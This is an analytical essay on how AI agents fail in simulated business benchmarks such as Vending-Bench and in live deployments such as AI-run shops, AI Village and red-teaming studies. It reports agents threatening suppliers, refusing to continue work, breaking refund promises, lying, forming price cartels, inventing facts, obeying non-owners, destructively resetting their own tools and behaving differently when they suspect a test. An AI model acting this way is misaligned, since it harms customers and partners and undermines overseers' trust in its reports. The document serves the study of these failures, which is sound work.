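| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
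| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 |

Sonnet's results varied a lot across its five runs. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human had missed. It sold nothing in its worst run and increased its net worth in only three. The human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried, but nobody tested this. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest figures are identical, so its row may also describe a single run.

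### How the simulated businesses collapsed

Most of the collapses that Backlund and Petersson describe began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the expected arrival date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. The goods were not due until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for a larger explanation.

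Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. After failing to stock the machine, it looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and declared the business closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee, which Sonnet tried to report to the FBI as cybercrime. An automatic message kept telling the agent to continue its mission. Sonnet, which by its own count still had $476, refused, saying that the business was dead and was now a matter for law enforcement. It later cited the laws of physics as another reason.

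Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked only once, too early. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. It demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50, then threatened "total nuclear legal intervention".

Some agents just stopped working. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it was going to take, without taking any. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, begged for something to do and began writing about itself in the third person, as a listless agent with no hope of good news. In the story, the agent noticed the date on an old delivery email and realised that the goods had arrived after all. Gemini then had the machine restocked and made some sales.

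### Whether memory was to blame

To find out whether a full context window caused the collapses, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the average day it stopped selling. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not be the only explanation.

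The correlation depends heavily on one model, though. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111, far from the pattern of the other models. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.81.

Even the higher figure would not prove that full windows cause collapses. A model that writes fewer messages a day gets through more simulated days before the 2,000-message limit, so both of its dates tend to be later. In the same study, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window, which suggests that more history can hurt, but agents also collapsed with a window of only 10,000 tokens. In the interview with Latent Space, one of the founders said it was almost their main takeaway that very full context windows crash the models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Vending-Bench therefore can't settle whether Andon Labs staff were right to suggest that Mona's ordering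 problems came from its context window.

### The failures compared

In the table below, "clearly" means a simulated agent had already done much the same thing in similar circumstances. "In kind" means a simulated agent had shown a related weakness but not the behaviour itself. These judgements draw on the records of both the simulation and the shop, and resemblances are easier to see now than they were in March 2025.

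| Failure in a shop or café | Closest event in Vending-Bench | Foreshadowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive agent wrote about a nuclear payment apocalypse when refunds were delayed | Haiku threatened nuclear legal action over a delivery | Clearly |
| Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" about its own ordering mistakes | Sonnet used the same word to head an email about a fee it had misunderstood | Clearly |
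| Claudius and Seymour Cash spent the night on "eternal transcendence" | Sonnet, receiving only automatic reminders, wrote about physics and quantum collapse | In kind |
| Luna lost track of its staff handbook | Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them back | In kind |
| Mona bought far more than the café could use | Sonnet ordered new products instead of using those in storage | In kind |
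| Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss | GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but charged too little to earn as much | In kind |
| Agents invented a payment account, a tool and a pricing team | Sonnet acted as if a support team existed | In kind |
| Claudius claimed to be human | Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated itself as a character | In kind, at most |
| Claudius gave discounts to customers who argued for them | None; customers could not write | Absent |
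| Claudius declared an employee chief executive | None; there were no voters | Absent |
| Two agents agreed to an illegal onion contract | None; no customer could propose one | Absent |
| Luna let an employee's lateness keep the shop shut | None; there were no employees | Absent |

In both clear matches, an agent treated a minor problem as a catastrophe. A reader of the paper could have predicted that a real shop's agent would eventually send alarming messages to a supplier. That prediction would have been useful, but it would not have covered the failures in which the agent gave away the most money or store credit.

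Backlund and Petersson's expectations also provide some evidence, which doesn't depend on matching simulated failures to the shop's failures afterwards. They had designed the simulation, yet they expected Claudius to spend its time analysing snack sales, so if the simulated runs contained a warning about persuasive customers, they had missed it.

### Discounts, bodies and votes

Backlund and Petersson attribute the simulated collapses to agents misreading their situation. The only sign of softness on price is that GPT-4o mini charged low prices, which nobody had talked it into. A defender of simulation could still argue that Claudius's discounts were just one example of an agent being too obliging, and that a simulated agent could show the same weakness by accepting a supplier's first price, which would be a reasonable thing to test.

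The weakness has appeared in a live setting with a different company's model. Petersson said in a 2026 talk to engineers that a customer asked the café's agent, then running on Gemini, for a 99% discount and got it. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 partly for this reason. The new agent then refused an influencer who wanted something free in return for promoting the café to 17,000 followers, although Petersson thought the deal looked worthwhile.

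Claudius's claim to have a body is harder to classify. Gemini 2.0 Flash also moved away from its usual assistant character, and the two episodes ended in similar ways. Gemini went back to work after telling a story in which its character found an email, and Claudius did so after recording a meeting that had never happened. But Gemini's character was still a computer program, and at one point wondered if it was only a collection of algorithms. Haiku signed a threatening business email as John Johnson, but Claudius went much further by promising to deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer. The simulation gave reason to expect that an agent might lose its usual character, but little reason to expect that it would tell customers it was coming in person.

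Anthropic attributed the disputed vote to Claudius's confusion. Petersson told Latent Space that the employee had convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him and resigned the next day. In either version, the failure required several people to write to the agent for their own reasons. Agents in Vending-Bench also acted on false beliefs, but these came from misreading deliveries and rules, not from a group of colleagues misleading them for fun.

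### What live customers explain

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says the real world is more complex, but the biggest reason for the gap between simulation and shop was that people could interact with the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". The simulated customers were only the sales formula, rather than the bots PYMNTS describes, which makes his explanation more plausible.

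His explanation fits the office shop well. The discounts, the metal cubes, the onion contract and the chief executive vote all involved messages from people. It fits the café less well, because no customer asked Mona for 120 eggs or 3,000 rubber gloves. Those orders had more to do with the agent being unable to see the kitchen.

No one ran the same model in both settings, with and without talkative customers. The shop used a different model from the simulation, and many of its customers were trying to break it. Results in the simulation were also mixed. Sonnet beat the human on average, but it made no sales at all in one run, which was a worse commercial failure than any of Claudius's.

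### Failures that appeared in simulation first

Andon Labs used lessons from real shops to build a second version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the new version adds suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

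Andon Labs added refund demands to make the simulation more like real life, and they exposed a failure in a newer model that the office shops had not shown. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 told a simulated customer that it would refund a faulty product, but it never paid. The founders told Latent Space that the model had weighed honesty against the thought that every dollar mattered. Anthropic's shop had almost the opposite problem, since Seymour Cash had tripled refunds.

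In the Arena version, several agents run machines in the same place, buy from the same suppliers and can email one another. Opus 4.6 got Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings. Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer, although it had ordered from competitors, and got a 40% discount. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists similar deceptions alongside a score of $8,017.59 in Vending-Bench 2, then a record.

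The founders found the misconduct without setting out to look for it. They told Latent Space that they used to ask Claude Code to search the records for anything interesting enough to post on Twitter. It found nothing they considered interesting for earlier models, but Petersson recalled that for Opus 4.6 it reported ten lies and about a hundred instances of price-fixing. Like the appeal to the FBI, this misconduct appeared in the records, not the scores. The office shop could not have revealed the price-fixing because it had no competing agents.

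It is less clear how these agents would behave in a real shop. Petersson says that telling a model it would be scored only on ethics stopped the misconduct, and that instructions between the two extremes produced intermediate amounts of it. In his talk, he described Fable 5, a later Claude model, reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. An agent that reasons this way may treat a customer better if it recognises that the customer is real.

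Later Claude models differed in how often they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and also earned less. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, though Andon Labs says this does not fully explain the difference in cartel formation.

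In July 2026, Opus 5 led Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much. Unlike that estimate, the human figure of $844.05 in the first version came from a person doing the job. In an Arena round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

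### Simulations built from real records

Other researchers have focused on making the simulated business more realistic. Several benchmarks from 2026 put agents in charge of online shops, and another, RetailBench, simulates a supermarket. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark closest to Vending-Bench. In its simulation, one agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. Orders take three days to arrive, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

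Shi and colleagues based their demand formula on six months of sales from 99 real machines. When they checked it against eight later weeks, it reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, but its weekly errors for individual machines were much larger. They assumed how customers respond to prices instead of measuring it.

Each of five models was run three times and compared with a fixed set of stock-control rules. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules, finishing with an average of about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the rules. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

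Some of the mistakes in AutoVend resemble those in the real businesses. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had not sold any for weeks. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the order, then made the same four impossible requests five days later, much as Claudius had abandoned discount codes and then brought them back. AutoVend came out after the café had opened, so it did not foreshadow the failures there, but it shows that researchers can study overordering without a real café.

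AutoVend might also expose the kind of mistake that GPT-5.5 made in Stockholm. When Andon Labs asked the agent to justify the café's opening hours, it found that there had been no sales outside them and concluded that they were the best hours, but the café had never opened at any other time. Agents in AutoVend could make a similar mistake, because they see what they sold but not what customers would have bought if it had been in stock. However, AutoVend still uses a formula to simulate those customers.

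Andon Labs has tried to get around this by copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and simulating only what happens next. A listener to one of the company's radio stations, run by Gemini, asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. Petersson's team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. A model that refuses all 25 times could still have a failure rate of up to about 11%, but the replays gave the team far more information than the original broadcast could have. The team knew to test this request because a real listener had made it.

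## Which features of open settings produce failures that sandboxed tests miss

Andon Labs could replay the radio station's mistake a hundred times because the only outside input it needed was a listener's request for that song. Open settings usually combine several features. The agent runs for weeks and relies on notes it wrote itself, people approach it for their own reasons, companies such as Apple impose rules on it, other agents send it messages, and its actions have lasting effects. The agent may also behave differently depending on whether it thinks the setting is real. If researchers knew which feature had caused a failure, they could often add just that one to a sandbox.

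### Duration and self-written memory

The AI Village project gives agents built on different companies' models a Linux computer each, full internet access, a Google workspace and a shared group chat. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months. From April to December 2025, the organisers set 16 open-ended goals for 19 models, including raising money for charity (the agents raised about $2,000) and selling merchandise. Each goal took between 20 and 80 hours. The agents worked two hours every weekday at first and four or more by the end of the year.

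Some agents dropped their goals. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned work for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking but believed for two weeks that it was trapped, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers had to intervene. Some of these failures may have been specific to those models, since GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals like this and Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks without expressing distress.

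Gemini's memory may have made things worse. During the merchandise contest, it recorded one interface error after another in its notes, so it came to expect that the next misclick would be a system fault too. We can't tell from AI Village whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit, because each model had only one copy with one accumulated memory.

A sandbox can provide more copies of an agent. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 copies of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on an identical simulated island with no internet access. Every hour for 30 hours, the software reset the session and the island but kept each copy's notes and programs. The copies took up different activities even though they started identically. The study was not about failures, and 30 hours is short, but researchers could use the same design to count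 how many copies persuade themselves of a belief like Gemini's.

Researchers can also vary memory in a live setting. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), four agents posted on a social network. Each had a different combination of autonomy (high or low) and memory (full, or files that the software wiped after every session). The agent with high autonomy and full memory asked questions more than three times as often as any of the others. With only one agent per combination, this difference could easily be due to chance.

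*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that long runs don't require live contact. It replays several weeks of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. The clock advances only when the agent waits, and the agent sees only what was public by the simulated time. The eight tasks include writing a daily news digest and raising an alert before a price moves. Depending on the version of the scaffold, the agent chooses how long to sleep, writes a small program to watch for events, or manages a schedule of jobs.

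On the digest task, an agent running on a Claude Haiku model worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. On the last day it tried to deliver all the missing digests at once, contrary to its instructions. The scaffold discarded old history when the context grew too long but always kept the instructions, so the agent still had them. Another agent decided to wait for more comments before sending its notifications, and missed them.

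Other problems began on the first day, when agents predicting which Reddit posts would become popular often chose a sleeping interval and kept it for the whole run. In one run, a Qwen-3.7-plus agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs in which the agent woke every six hours. Running three agents at once and following whichever had done best so far improved the average score on this task for both models tested, because a bad early choice no longer ruined the whole run.

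Jin and colleagues tested eight models, with three to six runs for each set-up. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same scaffold were the largest source of variation. They attribute part of this variation to persistent behaviour, such as an agent repeatedly sleeping too long. A single month in a real shop could therefore give a misleading picture of an agent. Simulated runs are affordable to repeat, with reported average costs of about $4 to $16 per run.

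In the replayed world, nothing the agent does can change the news, and no reader will complain that the digest has stopped arriving. In live use, a complaint in the second week might have prompted the agent to resume, so contact with people can hide failures as well as produce them.

### People with aims of their own

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and an email account, and ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the researchers' own machines. It could rewrite its own files, including its instructions, and people and other agents could message it on Discord.

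The paper describes 11 cases where something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, accepted a false identity as real, wasted computing resources and damaged their own systems. They also passed on harmful instructions and a defamatory claim. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen.

In one case, an agent called Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained and rejected every remedy Ash proposed. Ash first offered to remove the name and eventually agreed to leave the server, and it stopped helping people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it to. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to respond to distress made these escalating concessions possible. The complaint was also partly justified, which gave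 the researcher leverage.

Agents did better against messages that looked like attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a request that claimed special authority, and another would not forge the sender of an email even when a researcher presented the request as a harmless challenge. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked. A tester with a fixed list of tricks might have stopped earlier and concluded that the agent was secure.

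So people can be essential to a failure even when the setting is mostly closed. A laboratory can recruit them, but people told to break an agent will look for weaknesses and may never think to ask it for a metal cube. The study also provides little evidence about how agents behave when left alone. Its agents rarely acted without a person prompting them, partly because their scheduling software was faulty.

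Some failures occur without prompting from people. The AI Village closed its chat to outsiders partway through the merchandise contest. Agents then began telling strangers about partnerships with charities that did not exist.

### Outside platforms and their rules

The App Store trial, which Kapoor and colleagues call CRUX #1, was the first in a planned series. The phone number the agent invented was reserved for fiction, but Apple still approved the app.

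The team had rehearsed the task twice and found several faults in the set-up. It ended both rehearsals before the submission and review stages to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. That may be why the phone number problem did not come up until the main run.

A copy of Apple's form might have led the agent to invent the number again, but it could not have shown that Apple would accept the number or approve an app with a sound switch that did nothing. Whoever built the copy would have had to guess what Apple checks. The same problem arises whenever an outside company's rules are partly secret or its staff use their judgement. Even in the real trial, Kapoor and colleagues could not see how the agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers made no serious objection.

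The one avoidable intervention, over the lost login details, had less to do with Apple. After someone helped, the agent found a stored key in the expected place and continued without signing in. A long sandboxed task could test for that kind of lapse.

The model supplier's service is another outside platform. When a researcher asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the agent gathered the information it needed, but its reply broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues blame interference by the supplier's service, which also cut off answers on other politically sensitive subjects. A sandbox connected to that service would show the problem, but one running a local copy of the model might miss it.

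### Several agents together

While the AI Village's agents were planning a public event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and each of them lost more than eight hours to the mistake. If o3 had been working alone, it would have wasted only its own time. According to AI Village, o3 tended to make up placeholder data when it could not find real data, then forget that it was fake. The organisers eventually removed o3 for spreading false information.

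The group chat had a different effect in a contest to win as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, the agents stuck with whichever game they tried first. The difference came from the chat and had little to do with the internet connection.

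In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux saw its own earlier Discord messages, labelled with its own user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

An owner had earlier panicked and shut Flux down because it seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another agent, but a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a loop deliberately by telling Flux and Ash to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, so the direct cost was small. Flux also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

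Agents can also protect one another. A researcher asked two of the agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. The one that refused then warned the other, and they agreed to be more cautious.

None of these exchanges depended on the public, so a sandbox with several agents and a shared channel could reproduce them. Vending-Bench's Arena version has already produced price-fixing in a similar setup.

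### Lasting consequences

Many controlled tests start each run from a clean state, which can hide the damage an agent does to its own future work. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation, it reset its whole email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, but Ash could no longer use email, and its owner had to reinstall the software. A sandbox can reproduce this failure if it preserves its state and somebody checks the mailbox.

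Effects on outsiders are harder to simulate. While promoting their projects, Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails. Only dozens arrived, because most of the addresses did not exist. Most of the emails contained invented claims about charity partnerships or people adopting the agents' game. A sandbox could have recorded the same messages without delivering them, and a careful reader would have spotted the invented claims.

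The organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it intended to make something up and then did so. Agents also made false claims with no sign of intent, which a search for stated intentions would have missed.

When the organisers asked for acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients regarded as spam. Nothing in the text of a polite thank-you email marks it as a failure, and a simulated recipient might well have been pleased. The organisers have since told agents not to send unsolicited messages. AI Village accepts that it could have foreseen all such incidents, but says it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take.

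### Whether the agent thinks the setting is real

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results. The model may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

In 2025, researchers documented several models recognising that they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. It also cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test.

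Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. There were 413 test records and 333 real ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

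*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models also represent the distinction internally, since a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activity. In one case it describes, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

A real setting should remove some of the clues that the agent is being tested. Real customers don't all write like the same language model, and a real supplier has a history that the agent can look up. The figures from Li and colleagues fit this idea. Three of the strongest models labelled records from a selection of benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, six models labelled real coding sessions as tests about 41% of the time when Claude Opus had done the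 work and about 60% when Gemini had. The two experiments used different questions and judges, so the comparison is rough. The models were also judging finished records, and none of these studies put the same agent in a real business and in a simulated copy of it.

Even 41% is a high rate of suspicion for sessions that were real. The AI Village's agents had real computers and real internet access, yet by late 2025 they increasingly assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". During a test in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent told a researcher, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't."

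Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They doubt that concealment will keep working, since later models may read about the trials they publish. They also argue that awareness matters less for a test of ability, since an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. This argument does not carry over to a search for failures, because an agent could avoid a bad habit for as long as it thinks somebody is watching.

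### Whether the shop's artificial parts caused the identity episode

Claudius's claim to be human is one of the best-known failures from an open setting, but the artificial parts of that setting may have helped cause it. The agent had false information about who its wholesalers were and how its messages travelled, and it may have invented a story to reconcile facts that did not fit together. If so, the failure came from flaws in the imitation of a business and might never occur in a shop with real suppliers and working email.

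Flux's case makes this more plausible, because the way Discord labelled messages was enough to confuse the agent about who it was talking to. But in early 2025, agents in the AI Village occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person, even though they had real internet access and real accounts, so models of that period may have been prone to the mistake even without a disguised email tool.

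Neither comparison can settle the matter, though a simulated rerun of 31 March might. Even if the false information was to blame, the episode might still be relevant to real businesses, which also give their agents outdated or contradictory information.

The table summarises the evidence for each feature and how well a sandbox could supply it.

| Feature | Evidence | How well a sandbox can supply it |
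|---|---|---|
| Duration and self-written memory | An agent slept for three weeks in a replay by Jin and colleagues; Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped | Well, with a simulated clock and notes that survive resets |
| People with aims of their own | Ash agreed to leave its server after a researcher rejected every remedy; customers talked Claudius into discounts | Partly; recruits can take part in a closed setting, but simulated people depend on someone's idea of what people want |
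| Outside platforms and their rules | An agent gave Apple an invented phone number; a model supplier's service cut off political answers | Well for known forms and rules, poorly for undocumented ones and for reviewers' decisions |
| Several agents together | Agents in the AI Village all believed in a contact list that did not exist; Flux mistook itself for a second copy | Well, with a shared channel |
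| Lasting consequences | Ash disabled its own email; people regarded the AI Village's thank-you emails as spam | Well for the agent's own files and accounts, poorly for the reactions of outsiders |
| The agent's belief that the setting is real | Models often recognise tests, but they also mistake real use for tests | Uncertain; realistic details help, but the studies here did not compare a real business with a simulated copy |

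## Whether the failures are new kinds or familiar weaknesses

Two people can disagree about whether a failure is new and both be right, because "new" can refer to its cause, to a combination of causes or to its consequences. For example, an agent that promises to deliver snacks while wearing a blue blazer seems new, but someone who has worked with language models for years may see only an invented fact and a model slipping out of character.

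### Three senses of "new"

A failure has a new cause if it comes from a tendency in the model that nobody had described. It is a new combination if known tendencies, together or with a particular scaffold, produced something that none of them would have produced alone. It has a new consequence if a known tendency causes a kind of harm it had not caused before, usually because the model now has access to money, staff or suppliers.

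Claudius's invented payment account was a familiar weakness with a new consequence. Chatbots had long cited articles that did not exist, but a customer who tries to pay into an invented account can lose money. The onion contract was closer to a new combination of familiar weaknesses. Claudius and Seymour Cash both tended to say yes to customers, and because they ran on the same model, Seymour's approval added little protection.

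When Anthropic says that its shop produced a variety of unexpected situations, it is mostly claiming that the combinations and consequences were new. A critic who replies that models have always made things up is denying that the cause was new, so both can be right. A developer retraining the model needs to know the cause, while a shop owner deciding whether to give an agent a credit card cares more about the consequences. Someone designing a test needs to know which combinations to try, which a list of causes doesn't provide.

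Nobody has shown that any of the shop episodes had a new cause, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because logs record what a model wrote and not the processing that produced it.

### Weaknesses that researchers had already described

Joshua Maynez and colleagues documented invented facts in machine-written summaries in 2020. Researchers had also studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users, before the shops opened, and they generally attribute it to training on human ratings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work on sycophancy from 2024 and a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that the resulting errors compound over a conversation. That fits Claudius's susceptibility to stories that someone built up gradually, and a tester who knew of the finding would have had a specific reason to try one.

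Claudius's return to discount codes resembles another known weakness, the tendency of models to gradually forget constraints set by the user and go back to their default behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Yan and colleagues showed this in 2024. Luna's lost handbook is a simpler case, since Mert Cemri and colleagues had already listed loss of conversation history as a multi-agent failure in 2025.

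### How researchers measured persona drift

The identity episode is harder to trace to a familiar weakness, and the closest earlier work is on persona drift. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds. They suggested that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation gets longer.

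*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, offers a way to measure drift inside a model. The researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing text. They then compared the averages:

v = average activation as the ordinary assistant − average activation when fully playing another role.

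The result is a direction v in the model's activation space. If h is the activation at some moment in a later reply, its projection onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The researchers next ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. All three models drifted only slightly when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from the assistant end in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. A model's position depended more on what the user had just said than on its previous position. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B was playing an information broker who dealt in insider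 trading. Several practical questions brought it back to the assistant range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

To reduce drift, the researchers used activation capping. With v scaled to length one and τ as the lowest acceptable projection, they adjusted the activation at several layers of the model:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The formula raises a reply's projection to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the reply unchanged. It cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on moderately sized, open, non-reasoning models.

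The finding that coding keeps models in character needs some qualification. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions from people using coding agents. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In a session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour than they did after the filler. For instance, a model might say in a fresh chat that it had no preferences, but choose Python after hours of debugging.

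Across the 57 sessions, the drift appeared by the first tenth of a session and did not keep growing. Compaction made almost no difference on average. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual tone, but other inserted text often worked as well, so the reminder's effect may not have been specific to the persona. The size of the drift is uncertain because ratings from five judge models differed even on whether the average change was a decline. When Ding and colleagues asked the models directly about their identity, the answers barely changed. Long stretches of work may therefore make a model chattier and more opinionated without leading it to claim to be human.

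### Whether drift explains the identity episode

Some of the evidence fits Claudius well. *The Assistant Axis* reports that Qwen invented human lives when it was artificially pushed away from the assistant end. Told to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Without the push, it gave its real name and the company that made it. Claudius's claim to have visited Evergreen Terrace was the same sort of invention. Claudius also had some material to work with, because Anthropic's system prompt called it a digital agent but also the owner of a vending machine, with a name and a home office.

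The trigger fits less well, because the episode began with an exchange about restocking, and practical exchanges like this tended to keep the three models in character. The direction of the change also fits poorly. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that over 100 turns, models told to be cold became warmer and models told to be sarcastic became less so, each moving back towards its own default. Claude identifies itself as an AI by default, so if the system prompt had merely lost its influence, Claudius should have sounded more like Claude and less like a human.

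Alternatively, Claudius may not have moved far from the assistant character. When the researchers pushed two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, towards the assistant end, the models described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The assistant character seems to derive partly from human characters, so a model might claim to be human while staying fairly close to the assistant character.

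Anthropic's account doesn't include measurements of the model's activations, so persona drift describes the episode but doesn't yet explain it. But the research suggests a prediction that someone with the logs could test. In the three open models, questions or objections about the model's own nature tended to increase drift, and employees raised such an objection when they told Claudius that a language model can't wear clothes. If Claudius behaved like those models, the employees' objections may have prolonged the episode, and a few ordinary snack orders would have ended it sooner.

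### Copies of one model left to talk

Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, a technical report released with them in May 2025, describes a "spiritual bliss" state in its assessment of model welfare. The state appeared when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other in a test. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy reflects the other's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, so a small bias grows with every turn.

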